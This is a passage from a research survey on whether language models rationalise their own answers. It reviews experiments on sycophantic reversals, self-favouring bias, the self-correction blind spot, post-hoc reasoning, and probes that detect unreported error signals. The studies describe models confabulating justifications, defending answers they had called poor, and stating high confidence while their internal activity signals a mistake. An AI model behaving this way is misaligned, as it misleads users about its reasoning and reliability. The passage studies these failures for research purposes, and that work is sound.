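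A model is justified in keeping its answer when it has good grounds for it. If it says Melbourne on good grounds and a user objects, it should keep that answer, and it may even start out suspicious of the objection. Schwitzgebel and Ellis compare this to reading a study by ice-cream manufacturers which finds that ice cream prolongs life. A reader who looks for the flaw in that study isn't rationalising.

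Giving way to pressure is the opposite failure, in which the model drops Melbourne because the user seems displeased. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) separated this from rationalisation by testing 15 models on 200 pairs of AI replies. Each model chose the better reply and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly told it that it had chosen the other reply and asked why. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. A model that accepts the statement and defends the reply will argue for whichever answer it takes to be its own. DeepSeek-V3, for example, called one reply unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after being told it had chosen it.

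When openly pressed to change their minds, the models gave up their real choices far more often, at a median rate of 91.4% across the 13 models Wu could compare. Their resistance to the calm false statement depended partly on having their earlier reasons in view. When DeepSeek-R1 had given a choice without reasons, its rate of accepting the statement rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. People did no better in a similar experiment by Wu, in which 50 annotators failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps and many then justified the reply they had rejected.

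The same model can be too reluctant to change its answers in one setting and too willing in another. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), an untrained base model left its answer unchanged in 95% of cases when it reviewed the answer once. When it faced its own argument against the answer, it abandoned more right answers than when unchallenged. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained only to resist persuasion, or only to accept it, overcorrected. Penalising a model for keeping its answers would risk the same overcorrection.

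### Four hard cases

| Case | Example | Rationalises the first answer? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, invented reasons | Keeps Melbourne "because a fire had closed the parliament in Canberra" | Yes, if it would have invented reasons for Canberra too | On the critique only |
| Wrong answer kept after a fair check | Keeps Canberra because it doesn't know the date of the move | No | None, beyond earning no reward for a right answer |
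| Wrong answer replaced by another | Changes Canberra to Sydney | No | None for the change, but no reward for a correction |
| Right change, bad reason | Changes Canberra to Melbourne "because Melbourne has always been the capital" | No | On the critique only |

If a model invents reasons for a right answer, penalising the answer would teach it to abandon right answers. The penalty should apply to the false statement about the fire. Rationalising is harder to deal with when the model happens to find true and relevant reasons, because nothing in the critique is wrong and only the model's behaviour on other answers could reveal the rationalising.

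Penalising a model can't give it a fact it lacks. If training punishes it for keeping the answer Canberra after a fair check, the model will probably learn to change answers it has no reason to doubt, including some that are right. A penalty would be fair if the model claimed more certainty in its critique than the check supported, but the penalty should apply to the stated certainty.

A model that changes its answer from Canberra to Sydney may have correctly ruled out Canberra in its critique and then guessed badly. It deserves some credit for the critique, which a reward based only on the two answers can't give. Rewarding any change from a wrong answer would be worse, since a model could earn that reward by switching at random whenever it was unsure.

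The last case matters because a reward for the right answer also makes the text that led to it more likely. If a model learns that Melbourne has always been the capital, it will give the wrong answer when someone asks about 1950.

### Four observable tests

Nobody can observe what a model would have argued had its answer been wrong, so researchers use indirect tests. The simplest is to compare correctness before and after the critique. *First Try Matters* (2025) made this comparison within the long reasoning of eight models, treating everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. Reflection made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens (words or parts of words) but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The rest were not necessarily rationalisations, since a reflection on a right answer ought to confirm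 it. Comparing correctness also doesn't show whether a confirmation came from a careful check or whether the model would have given it anyway.

Another test attributes the same answer to someone else. If the model then supports it less, it had supported the answer partly because it wrote it, as *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found. The test doesn't detect a model that defends any text, whoever wrote it. The label may also change the result for unrelated reasons. For example, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) suggests that chat training gives models much more practice at answering messages from users and tools than at challenging their own reasoning.

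Researchers can also test whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. A fair reasoner has already accounted for the evidence it has, so it shouldn't be able to predict which way the next piece will move its belief. The Martingale Score measures this predictability without an answer key. But a model that never changes its confidence would pass, because its belief doesn't move at all. The test also needs many questions and can't identify a particular critique as a rationalisation.

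Finally, a person or another model can check whether the statements in the critique are true, as meta-verification does for a verifier's criticisms. This catches the invented fire in Canberra but misses the argument from Canberra's founding in 1913, where the date is true even though the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call inventing false premises confabulation and drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow non-entailment.

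### Reasoning written backwards from a known answer

Developers sometimes have good answers but no record of the reasoning behind them, so they show a model the question and the answer and ask it to write the missing steps. They then train other models on the result. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures to study how much the visible answer shapes the reasoning.

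Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the reasoning. It ignores words already in the question and gives rare words more weight. Trajectory anchoring uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a model is sure of the next token. At each point in the reasoning, it compares the entropy with and without the answer in view:

trajectory anchoring = average of (entropy without the answer − entropy with the answer)

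Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the reasoning. If the answer takes an average of 4 bits per token to predict from the question alone and 1 bit with the reasoning added, the score is (4 − 1) / 4, or 0.75. Sound reasoning also makes its conclusion easier to predict, so a high score is not proof of rationalisation. Peng and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores against two reference points: reasoning written without seeing the answer, and the answer itself pasted in as the reasoning.

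Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the overlap in words but made the writing process depend more on the answer.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Low on both trajectory and probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Hide the answer (stronger wording) | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
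| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Peng and colleagues compare the failure to what happens when people try not to think of a white bear and so keep thinking of it. The scores fit that explanation but don't establish it.

Their remedy has the model first write a skeleton, a list of steps labelled by function, such as planning, inference or backtracking. Each step has a short description without specific results, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of the ratio itself. The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. All three scores fall even though the answer stays visible throughout. In a further version, SSR-D, they fine-tuned a teacher model to write this way and used its output as training data.

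To see whether the difference matters, they trained models on reasoning written in each way for 100,000 questions. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard tests models on open-ended requests, MultiChallenge on long conversations, GPQA-Diamond on science questions and AIME 2025 on competition mathematics.

| Training data | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
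| None (original model) | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| No restriction | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer (stronger wording) | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The fall from 70.0 to 33.3 on AIME may not be due entirely to rationalised reasoning, because the training questions contained little mathematics of that kind and even SSR-D recovered only about 30% of the loss. Comparisons between the training sets are more informative because the sets used the same questions and answers. The skeleton helped on all four tests, although its gain on AIME amounts to only two of 30 problems. Some of SSR-D's extra advantage may come from its specially trained teacher.

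A self-critique loop resembles this set-up because the model writes its critique with its first answer in the prompt. Telling the model to ignore that answer might therefore hide its influence without removing it, though Peng and colleagues didn't test critiques. More generally, rewarding candid wording may change the wording without changing what drives the answer. When *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, the model wrote more steps, but their measured necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short texts to their writers' ages and genders, then told them the right answers. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence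 when it judged the texts without background information.

### Answers chosen before the reasoning

A model may settle on an answer before it starts to reason, even when none is supplied. Cox and colleagues tested this in five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity just before it began reasoning. The probe's score was how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and on social judgements, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

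They then pushed the models' internal activity towards the wrong answer. One model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible, but when pushed, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and changed its verdict. In other cases, the models stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The push continued while the models wrote their final answers, so it may have partly changed those answers directly rather than through the reasoning.

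A model that settles on an answer early can still change it. On the anachronism questions, deleting the reasoning changed at most a fifth of each model's answers, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half. Cox and colleagues also point out that deciding early saves effort when the first belief is right, and that trusting this belief over a faulty chain of reasoning can prevent an error. When the belief is wrong, the same habit produces confabulation and non-entailment.

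*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates genuine reasoning from rationalisation by testing whether altering the reasoning changes the answer. This shows whether the answer depends on the reasoning, but not whether the model would have argued as readily for a wrong answer. Reasoning also isn't necessarily dishonest just because the model would have given the same answer without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers mostly stayed the same when the model's initial belief was strong, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak.

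A model's account of why it chose an answer can't establish whether it is rationalising. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked two models to pick one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain its own choice. When the models later had to name their choice, their answers were spread across the options, and their explanations depended on the option they had named. When the prompt had supplied both a choice and a reason, the models reported that reason.

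Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied early commitment with a question that has an obvious answer. A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Qwen3-8B answered the question 210 times under five system prompts, with its long reasoning mode on or off. It recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation six times. Long reasoning had appeared to help in an earlier run only because a length limit cut off some of the answers. With a higher limit, the model recommended walking in at least 85% of the sampled runs under every prompt.

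Jo looked for an earlier commitment using a second model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Given the activity from just before the recommendation appeared, the second model answered "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in walking and in five of six that ended in driving. On unrelated text it answered "walk" only 17% of the time. This suggests that the first model's internal activity favoured walking even in runs where it later got the answer right. But the method was fragile. On text that already contained the recommendation to walk, the second model was right in 11 of 16 cases when given a choice between walking and driving, but in only two when given an open-ended question about what the answer would be.

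The study covers one question and one small model, and its evidence about internal activity comes from 22 runs, which showed no significant increase in commitment as the reasoning went on. It also does not show that the model was rationalising, because a model that never connected the car with the car wash would recommend walking too, as a sincere error. A better test would replace "walk" with "drive" in the model's first recommendation and check whether it defends driving just as fluently, then do the same with a question to which walking is the right answer.

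## Whether models favour an answer because it is their own

A language model has no memory of writing an answer, so the only signs of authorship when it reviews one are the answer's place in the conversation, any statement about who wrote it, and perhaps a familiar style. Researchers can hide the answer, move it or credit it to someone else without changing its content, and check whether the model defends it less.

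### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used this approach in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model answered with a letter, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each option. They rescaled these probabilities to match how often the model was right and used them as its confidence.

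A second message described advice from a fictitious language model and invited Gemma to change its answer. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100%. Gemma could see its first answer in half the trials, and "xx" replaced it in the other half. The experiment tested each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

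Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With blank advice, it never changed a visible answer. Some of this difference is due to chance rather than a preference for its own answer, because the model picks its words partly at random and has to generate an answer again when the first is hidden.

The confidence scores are better evidence, since they don't depend on which letter the model happened to draw. Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right with the answer hidden and no advice, but it was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was visible. Seeing the answer gave Gemma no new information about the city, because the answer came from the same knowledge it would use to answer again. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, a psychology term for added confidence in an option because one has already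 chosen it.

In a test of a simpler explanation, Gemma did not just copy the visible letter without rereading the question. The researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. But the task was very easy, and copying may matter more when a model is unsure.

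The model might also rely more on text in the prompt than on facts it has to recall. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The bias remained. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when that answer was visible and in 33.2% when it was hidden.

In the most direct test of ownership, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared: Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. They conclude that Gemma had favoured the answer because it was its own. But the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt had no such warning about Gemma. Even a model that doesn't favour its own answers might give less weight to one of unknown reliability. Including the warning in both prompts would have made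 the comparison fairer.

### Giving too much weight to contrary advice

The same experiment found the opposite error when the adviser disagreed. Bayes' rule gives the confidence a model should have left after contrary advice on a two-way choice. If *c* is its confidence in its first answer and *q* is the adviser's accuracy, then:

confidence after contrary advice = *c* × (1 − *q*) / [*c* × (1 − *q*) + (1 − *c*) × *q*]

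A model that is 75% confident in its answer and is given a contrary answer by an adviser with 70% accuracy should become 56% confident, a fall of 19 points. When Gemma's own answer was hidden from it, contrary advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, that would leave the model about 27% confident, so it would switch answers when it should have kept its own. Advice that agreed with Gemma raised its confidence by only about 1.1 times the correct amount.

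Gemma also gave way to advice that carried no information. When the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, Gemma tended to abandon its hidden answer if its initial confidence was below about 77%.

Other models also overreacted to contrary advice, though a visible first answer didn't protect all of them equally.

| Model | Changed hidden answer when contradicted | Changed visible answer when contradicted | Confidence change relative to Bayes' rule (answer hidden) |
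|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – |

GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank (0.7% of trials), but it gave up most of its visible answers when contradicted. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential. They also point out that a merely deferential model should overreact to agreement too, and these models barely did.

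This experiment didn't test self-critique loops, where any contradiction comes from the model's own critique. If the results carry over, a critique that finds no fault would leave the model overconfident, while one that finds a fault might lower its confidence too much. This is another reason to train against both errors and to mix hostile and friendly feedback.

### The same error in the model's turn or the user's

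A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers showing who wrote each part. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error in either the user's turn or the model's. A model replied that the answer is 2 when the user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same claim was in the model's own turn, it ended the turn without correcting it.

Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot and measures it as:

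blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn / share corrected in the user's turn)

On school mathematics problems with planted errors, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own turn and 65.2% of the time when it was in the user's. This gives a blind spot score of 1 − 0.019 / 0.652 = 0.971, where 1 would mean that the model corrected only the user's errors.

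The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without long reasoning was 64.5%. The tests covered trivial questions, school mathematics and harder problems with mistakes from real model solutions. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

The blind spot score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model corrects errors. On the harder problems, Llama corrected 18.1% of errors in the user's turn and 2.0% of errors in its own. The gap was only 16 percentage points, compared with 63 on school mathematics, but the score was still 0.889.

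The test also differs from a self-critique loop. To correct an error in its own turn, the model has to continue past what looks like the end of its answer, where it would usually stop, whereas it responds to an error in the user's message in a new turn. A critique prompt starts a new turn and asks for mistakes, so it may remove part of this obstacle.

### Adding "Wait" and training on corrections

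Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training, which shows that the models could already fix many of these errors. On school mathematics, their average accuracy after an error in their own turn rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached when the error was in the user's turn. Adding "But" or "However" raised accuracy to about 61%.

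However, "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, and every case in this benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how many right answers the models would change to wrong ones after the same hint. Asking "Are you sure?" made Llama3-8B change more of both its right and wrong answers on BoolQ, and "Wait" could have the same drawback.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows a model correcting itself. In most ordinary instruction datasets, the typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, since reasoning texts are much longer and "However" doesn't always introduce a correction.

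Tsui then tested the explanation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections. This reduced its average blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of checking rather than new mathematical knowledge.

| Test | Training | Corrected in user's turn | Corrected in model's turn | Blind spot |
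|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | Before | 79.7% | 13.6% | 0.829 |
| Trivial questions | After | 67.8% | 61.9% | 0.088 |
| School mathematics | Before | 65.2% | 1.9% | 0.971 |
| School mathematics | After | 55.6% | 36.3% | 0.347 |
| Harder mathematics | Before | 18.1% | 2.0% | 0.889 |
| Harder mathematics | After | 29.5% | 23.2% | 0.212 |

On two of the tests, the blind spot shrank partly because the model got worse at correcting the user's errors. If the model had still corrected 65.2% of them on school mathematics, its blind spot after training would have been 0.443 instead of 0.347. Most of the improvement, though, came from the model correcting far more errors in its own turn, which it did on all three tests.

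### Errors that models made themselves

Planted errors let researchers compare the same mistake in both positions, but a model might never have made that mistake itself. Tsui therefore also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B caught about four of 76 errors (5.3%) and Llama-3.1-8B caught about 14 of 130 (10.8%).

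Around nine in ten of the natural errors remained uncorrected after the move, perhaps because the models lacked the knowledge to fix them. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that models could fix about two-thirds of their real mistakes if they saw them as someone else's.

Tsui treats the range as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. It is less clear how many of those errors they caught because the speaker changed, since a second attempt alone can fix some errors.

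### How one answer affects the next

An earlier answer can also influence a model's answer to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open-weight models on pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?". There were 3,600 pairs, covering 120 subjects. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured the effect on the second:

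coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No". A positive coupling means that the first answer makes the same second answer more likely. Changing the first answer shifted the probability that the second would be "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

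The coupling was often negative. Depending on the model, it was positive for between 12% and 100% of the pairs. A negative coupling can be sensible, since a model that has called a tomato a fruit has some reason to deny that it's a vegetable. But the meaning of the questions can't explain the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, whose coupling was positive for 12% of pairs when told to answer as a survey respondent and for 81% when told to answer as a helpful assistant.

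Within each model, a single shared pattern of internal activity accounted for most of the effect. When Armstrong removed this pattern, at most 17% of the coupling remained. In the instruction-tuned models, removing a random pattern left at least 75% of the coupling.

In a self-critique loop, a wrong first answer might therefore distort the model's judgement of related facts that the critique relies on. But the negative couplings show that an earlier answer doesn't always make a model agree with itself. The experiment can't show whether ownership matters, because Armstrong didn't compare the model's answer with the same answer from another speaker. Armstrong also inserted the first answers instead of having the models generate them.

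### Crediting an answer to the model, the user or another AI

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) used 78 moral dilemmas to compare how different speakers influence a model's answer. Each of eight models rated its preference between two options on a seven-point scale. The researchers then showed the model a rating it hadn't favoured and described it as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as adopting this rating if the model then gave it a higher probability than the rating it had originally favoured.

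| Model | Credited to the model | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

In the other five models, which Wang and Koch describe as newer, the difference between "self" and "another AI" was much smaller. It ranged from 5 points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max.

They also varied the wording of "Note that your previous answer was" in four models. Across all four, removing "your" significantly reduced adoption of the rating, while removing "Note that" did not. In GPT-4o, however, removing either part reduced adoption, from 80.6% to 13.3% without "your" and to 24.2% without "Note that". Removing either part hardly affected GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

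The source mattered less once a model had adopted the rating. In the cases where GPT-4o had adopted the planted rating, it kept that rating about 24% of the time after an argument for its original choice, whoever the supposed source was. There were far fewer of these cases when the source was another AI, and those may have been dilemmas on which GPT-4o had only a weak preference.

These results show that a false claim of authorship can sway some models. They don't show that the models were defending errors, since the dilemmas had no right answers and a previous judgement can be a sensible guide to a close decision. Models may also respond differently to factual questions. In another experiment by the same researchers, models tended to resist moral views far from their own, but this pattern was mostly absent on 17 factual questions.

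### Attachment, conversational role and training

A model can be attached to an answer without having feelings. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model that sees it chose option B may take the choice itself as evidence that there were good reasons for it. This shortcut makes sense for a person who has forgotten the reasons, but a model can consult the same knowledge again. Kumaran and colleagues' attribution test supports this explanation, apart from the added warning about accuracy, and so do Wang and Koch's results for older models. The effects are smaller in newer models, which suggests that such attachment isn't inevitable.

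Conversational role is a better explanation for planted errors, because the models hadn't written them. Tsui measured how internal activity differed between errors in the model's turn and errors in the user's, then shifted Llama's activity towards the user pattern. On school mathematics, this raised the share of errors corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Llama corrected far more, 65.2%, when the error really was in the user's turn. "Wait" barely changed activity along this pattern, so it seems to work in another way. Tsui makes no claim about authorship itself, because moving the error also changed when the model got to respond.

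Other experiments also suggest that the apparent source of a claim matters. *The Self-Correction Illusion* found that presenting a claim as someone else's helped more than telling the model to distrust itself or repeating the claim within its own reasoning. However, each setting had only 30 trials, and a measure of internal activity did not predict which trials would succeed. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated the same work more favourably when it appeared in their own turn, especially if they had written it. Stating who wrote the work had little effect by itself.

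Training data may explain why the conversational role matters. The best-supported explanation for why models rarely correct themselves unprompted, based on Tsui's fine-tuning experiment, is that their training data contains too few corrections. Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, also had small or negative blind spots.

However, a lack of training examples that show mistakes being corrected can't be the whole explanation. With the same training, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after 4.5% of planted errors with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on. The reasoning model o1-preview also favoured its own answers in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, changing 18.1% of them when they were visible and 42.6% when they were hidden. A lack of practice at correcting mistakes doesn't readily explain why seeing an answer makes a model more confident in it.

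There is therefore stronger evidence that models have learned to treat an answer differently depending on whose turn it appears in than that they favour an answer because they wrote it. A better test would use right and wrong answers that models had given to factual questions. It would separately vary the real author, the stated author and the turn containing the answer, then count how often models corrected wrong answers and how often they changed right answers to wrong ones.

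Developers can already have a model review its work in a new session, where the work appears as outside input. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this but doesn't measure whether it removes the blind spot. Tsui's results for natural errors suggest that changing the speaker alone would help only modestly. They also don't show whether the models had any internal sign that the remaining answers were wrong.

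## Whether a model knows that the answer it defends is wrong

A model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it correctly says she was born in Chicago when asked separately where she was born. If it defends its first answer, it may be treating that answer as true at that moment, despite having learned a fact that rules it out. Or its internal activity may reflect that the answer is wrong without changing what it writes.

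A penalty for defending wrong answers would have to work differently in each case. If the model treats its answer as true, it has no detected mistake to report, so training would need to make it recall Clinton's birthplace before it names her. If it has already detected the mistake, training only needs to make it report it, and a penalty for failing to do so might be enough.

### Wrong answers that the model can refute

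Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied retraction, an unprompted admission that the answer just given is wrong. In some questions, they asked models to name a person with a given profession and birthplace. In others, they gave the name of a celebrity's little-known parent and asked for the child, which is hard for models even when they can name the parent of a given celebrity.

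They collected each model's wrong answers and asked the model separate questions about them, such as where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it. They then placed the answer in the model's turn, directly after the original question, and let the model continue. Another model judged whether the continuation admitted a problem, and its verdicts matched those of human judges in 77 of 80 cases.

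Recall is the share of wrong answers that a model retracts. Precision is the share of its retractions that concern wrong answers.

| Model | Birthplace: recall | Birthplace: precision | Celebrity: recall | Celebrity: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

Half of the answers in the birthplace test were wrong, so random retractions would have had a precision of about 50%. The models rarely retracted an answer, but most of the answers they retracted were wrong. Precision is less informative for Qwen and OLMo on the celebrity questions, where more than 80% of the answers were wrong and even random retractions would have had a precision above 80%.

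These rates depend on the size of the model and the wording of the question. Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53.0% of its wrong answers on the birthplace questions. The 8B Llama's recall rose to 46.1% when the question began "Can you name" and fell to 5.8% when it ended "Just name one". The 8B Llama usually stopped right after the name, before it could retract anything. Adding the word "is" after the name forced it to continue and raised recall to 57.4%. But Qwen almost never stopped after the name and still retracted few answers, so stopping early can't fully explain the low rates.

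### Reading and changing a momentary belief

Yang and Jia wanted to find out what the models represented as true as they answered, so they trained linear probes to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity just after each answer. The training data consisted of 2,400 general-knowledge and science answers, half of them right, and had nothing to do with retraction.

When Yang and Jia applied the probes to the birthplace and celebrity answers, the readings were better at predicting whether a model would retract an answer than whether the answer was right. Models tended to keep answers that the probe classified as true, including wrong ones. Three measures of ordinary uncertainty, such as how often the model gave the same answer when asked again, predicted Llama's retractions barely better than chance.

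Yang and Jia then changed the activity directly, which is called steering. They calculated the average difference in activity between right and wrong answers in the probe's training data, and added or subtracted it at the last token of a new answer. Steering towards "wrong" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, and steering towards "right" reduced retractions almost to zero. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's results on the birthplace questions. Its figures for right answers are calculated from the published recall and precision.

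| Version of the model | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 2.8% |
| Steered towards "wrong" | 92.7% | 87% |
| Steered towards "right" | 0.7% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned to retract | 84.5% | 24% |
| Steered according to a second probe | 74.2% | 18% |

Steering towards "wrong" barely helped the model choose which answers to retract. The steering does show that this activity affects retraction, but a penalty that only pushed a model in the same direction would make it retract correct answers too.

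Steering worked partly by making the model less likely to stop after the name and more likely to add details such as a birthplace. It also changed how the model used the name it had just written. Even with "is" added to prevent an early stop, steering raised recall from 57.4% to 97.2%. Yang and Jia traced most of this effect to the information that the attention mechanism carried forward from the answer, and far less of it to how much attention the answer received.

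The method also worked on some mathematics problems. Yang and Jia took 188 wrong GSM8K solutions and steered Llama towards "wrong" around the first mistake. Llama then reached the right answer in 37.8% of cases. Steering it towards "right" also fixed 17.6%, so almost half of the improvement may have come from disturbing the model rather than from the direction of the steering.

### What fine-tuning changed

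Yang and Jia next fine-tuned Llama on answers followed by either "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". On new birthplace questions, it retracted 84.5% of its wrong answers, but it also retracted about 24% of its right ones, up from 2.8%.

After this training, the original probes separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately, and the original steering directions still controlled retraction. Yang and Jia conclude that fine-tuning had made the model's momentary beliefs more accurate instead of just teaching it a new phrase. But the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, and some of the right answers came from the answer key because the models produced too few of their own. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned partly to distrust the kind of name it tends to produce.

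The original model may not have simply believed its mistakes. Yang and Jia trained a second probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers, and it told them apart with 82% accuracy. The model's activity apparently contained information about correctness, but the model made little use of it when deciding whether to retract. When Yang and Jia used this probe to choose the steering direction for each answer, the model retracted 74.2% of its wrong answers without fine-tuning.

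The study gives good evidence that a model's momentary state predicts retraction better than its stored knowledge does. The model could refute all the wrong answers, so stored knowledge alone can't explain why it retracted some and kept others. But a probe's reading is not a belief in the full sense, because a person who believed that Clinton was born in New York would say so when asked, whereas the model says Chicago. Yang and Jia also left out reasoning models, which often retract answers and explore alternatives before replying.

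### Error signals that don't reach the text

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that models detect errors in their reasoning but express confidence anyway. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's internal activity to predict whether the model's solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. On 200 new problems, the probe scored 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87).

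The probe may partly have detected hard problems instead of errors. It scored 0.79 after the first step of the reasoning, when in many cases no mistake can have happened yet. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and the wrong ones got higher error scores on average. But when they used the probe to pick the best of 12 solutions, accuracy was 62% for the 3B model, compared with 56% for a random pick, and 70% for a 7B model, compared with 72%. Taking the most common answer gave 75% for both models. If the models' activations had contained a clear signal of their mistakes, the probe should have picked correct solutions much more often.

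Asking the models to try again lowered accuracy by three points. When they retried only the answers that an answer key marked wrong, accuracy rose by only one point. A signal that predicts failure therefore doesn't necessarily help a model find a better answer. Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether training could teach a model to use the signal.

The evidence is somewhat stronger for reasoning models, which often produce several candidate answers before they finish. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether these candidates were correct. For a model based on Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.82 on that test and 0.80 on harder mathematics, but only 0.56 on logic questions, so it would be a poor basis for a penalty on that subject. Probes worked much worse on the ordinary Llama model. Stopping the reasoning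 once a probe rated an answer as correct cut token use by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy, so the models had information that they weren't using to decide when to stop.

### Mistakes that disappear from the final answer

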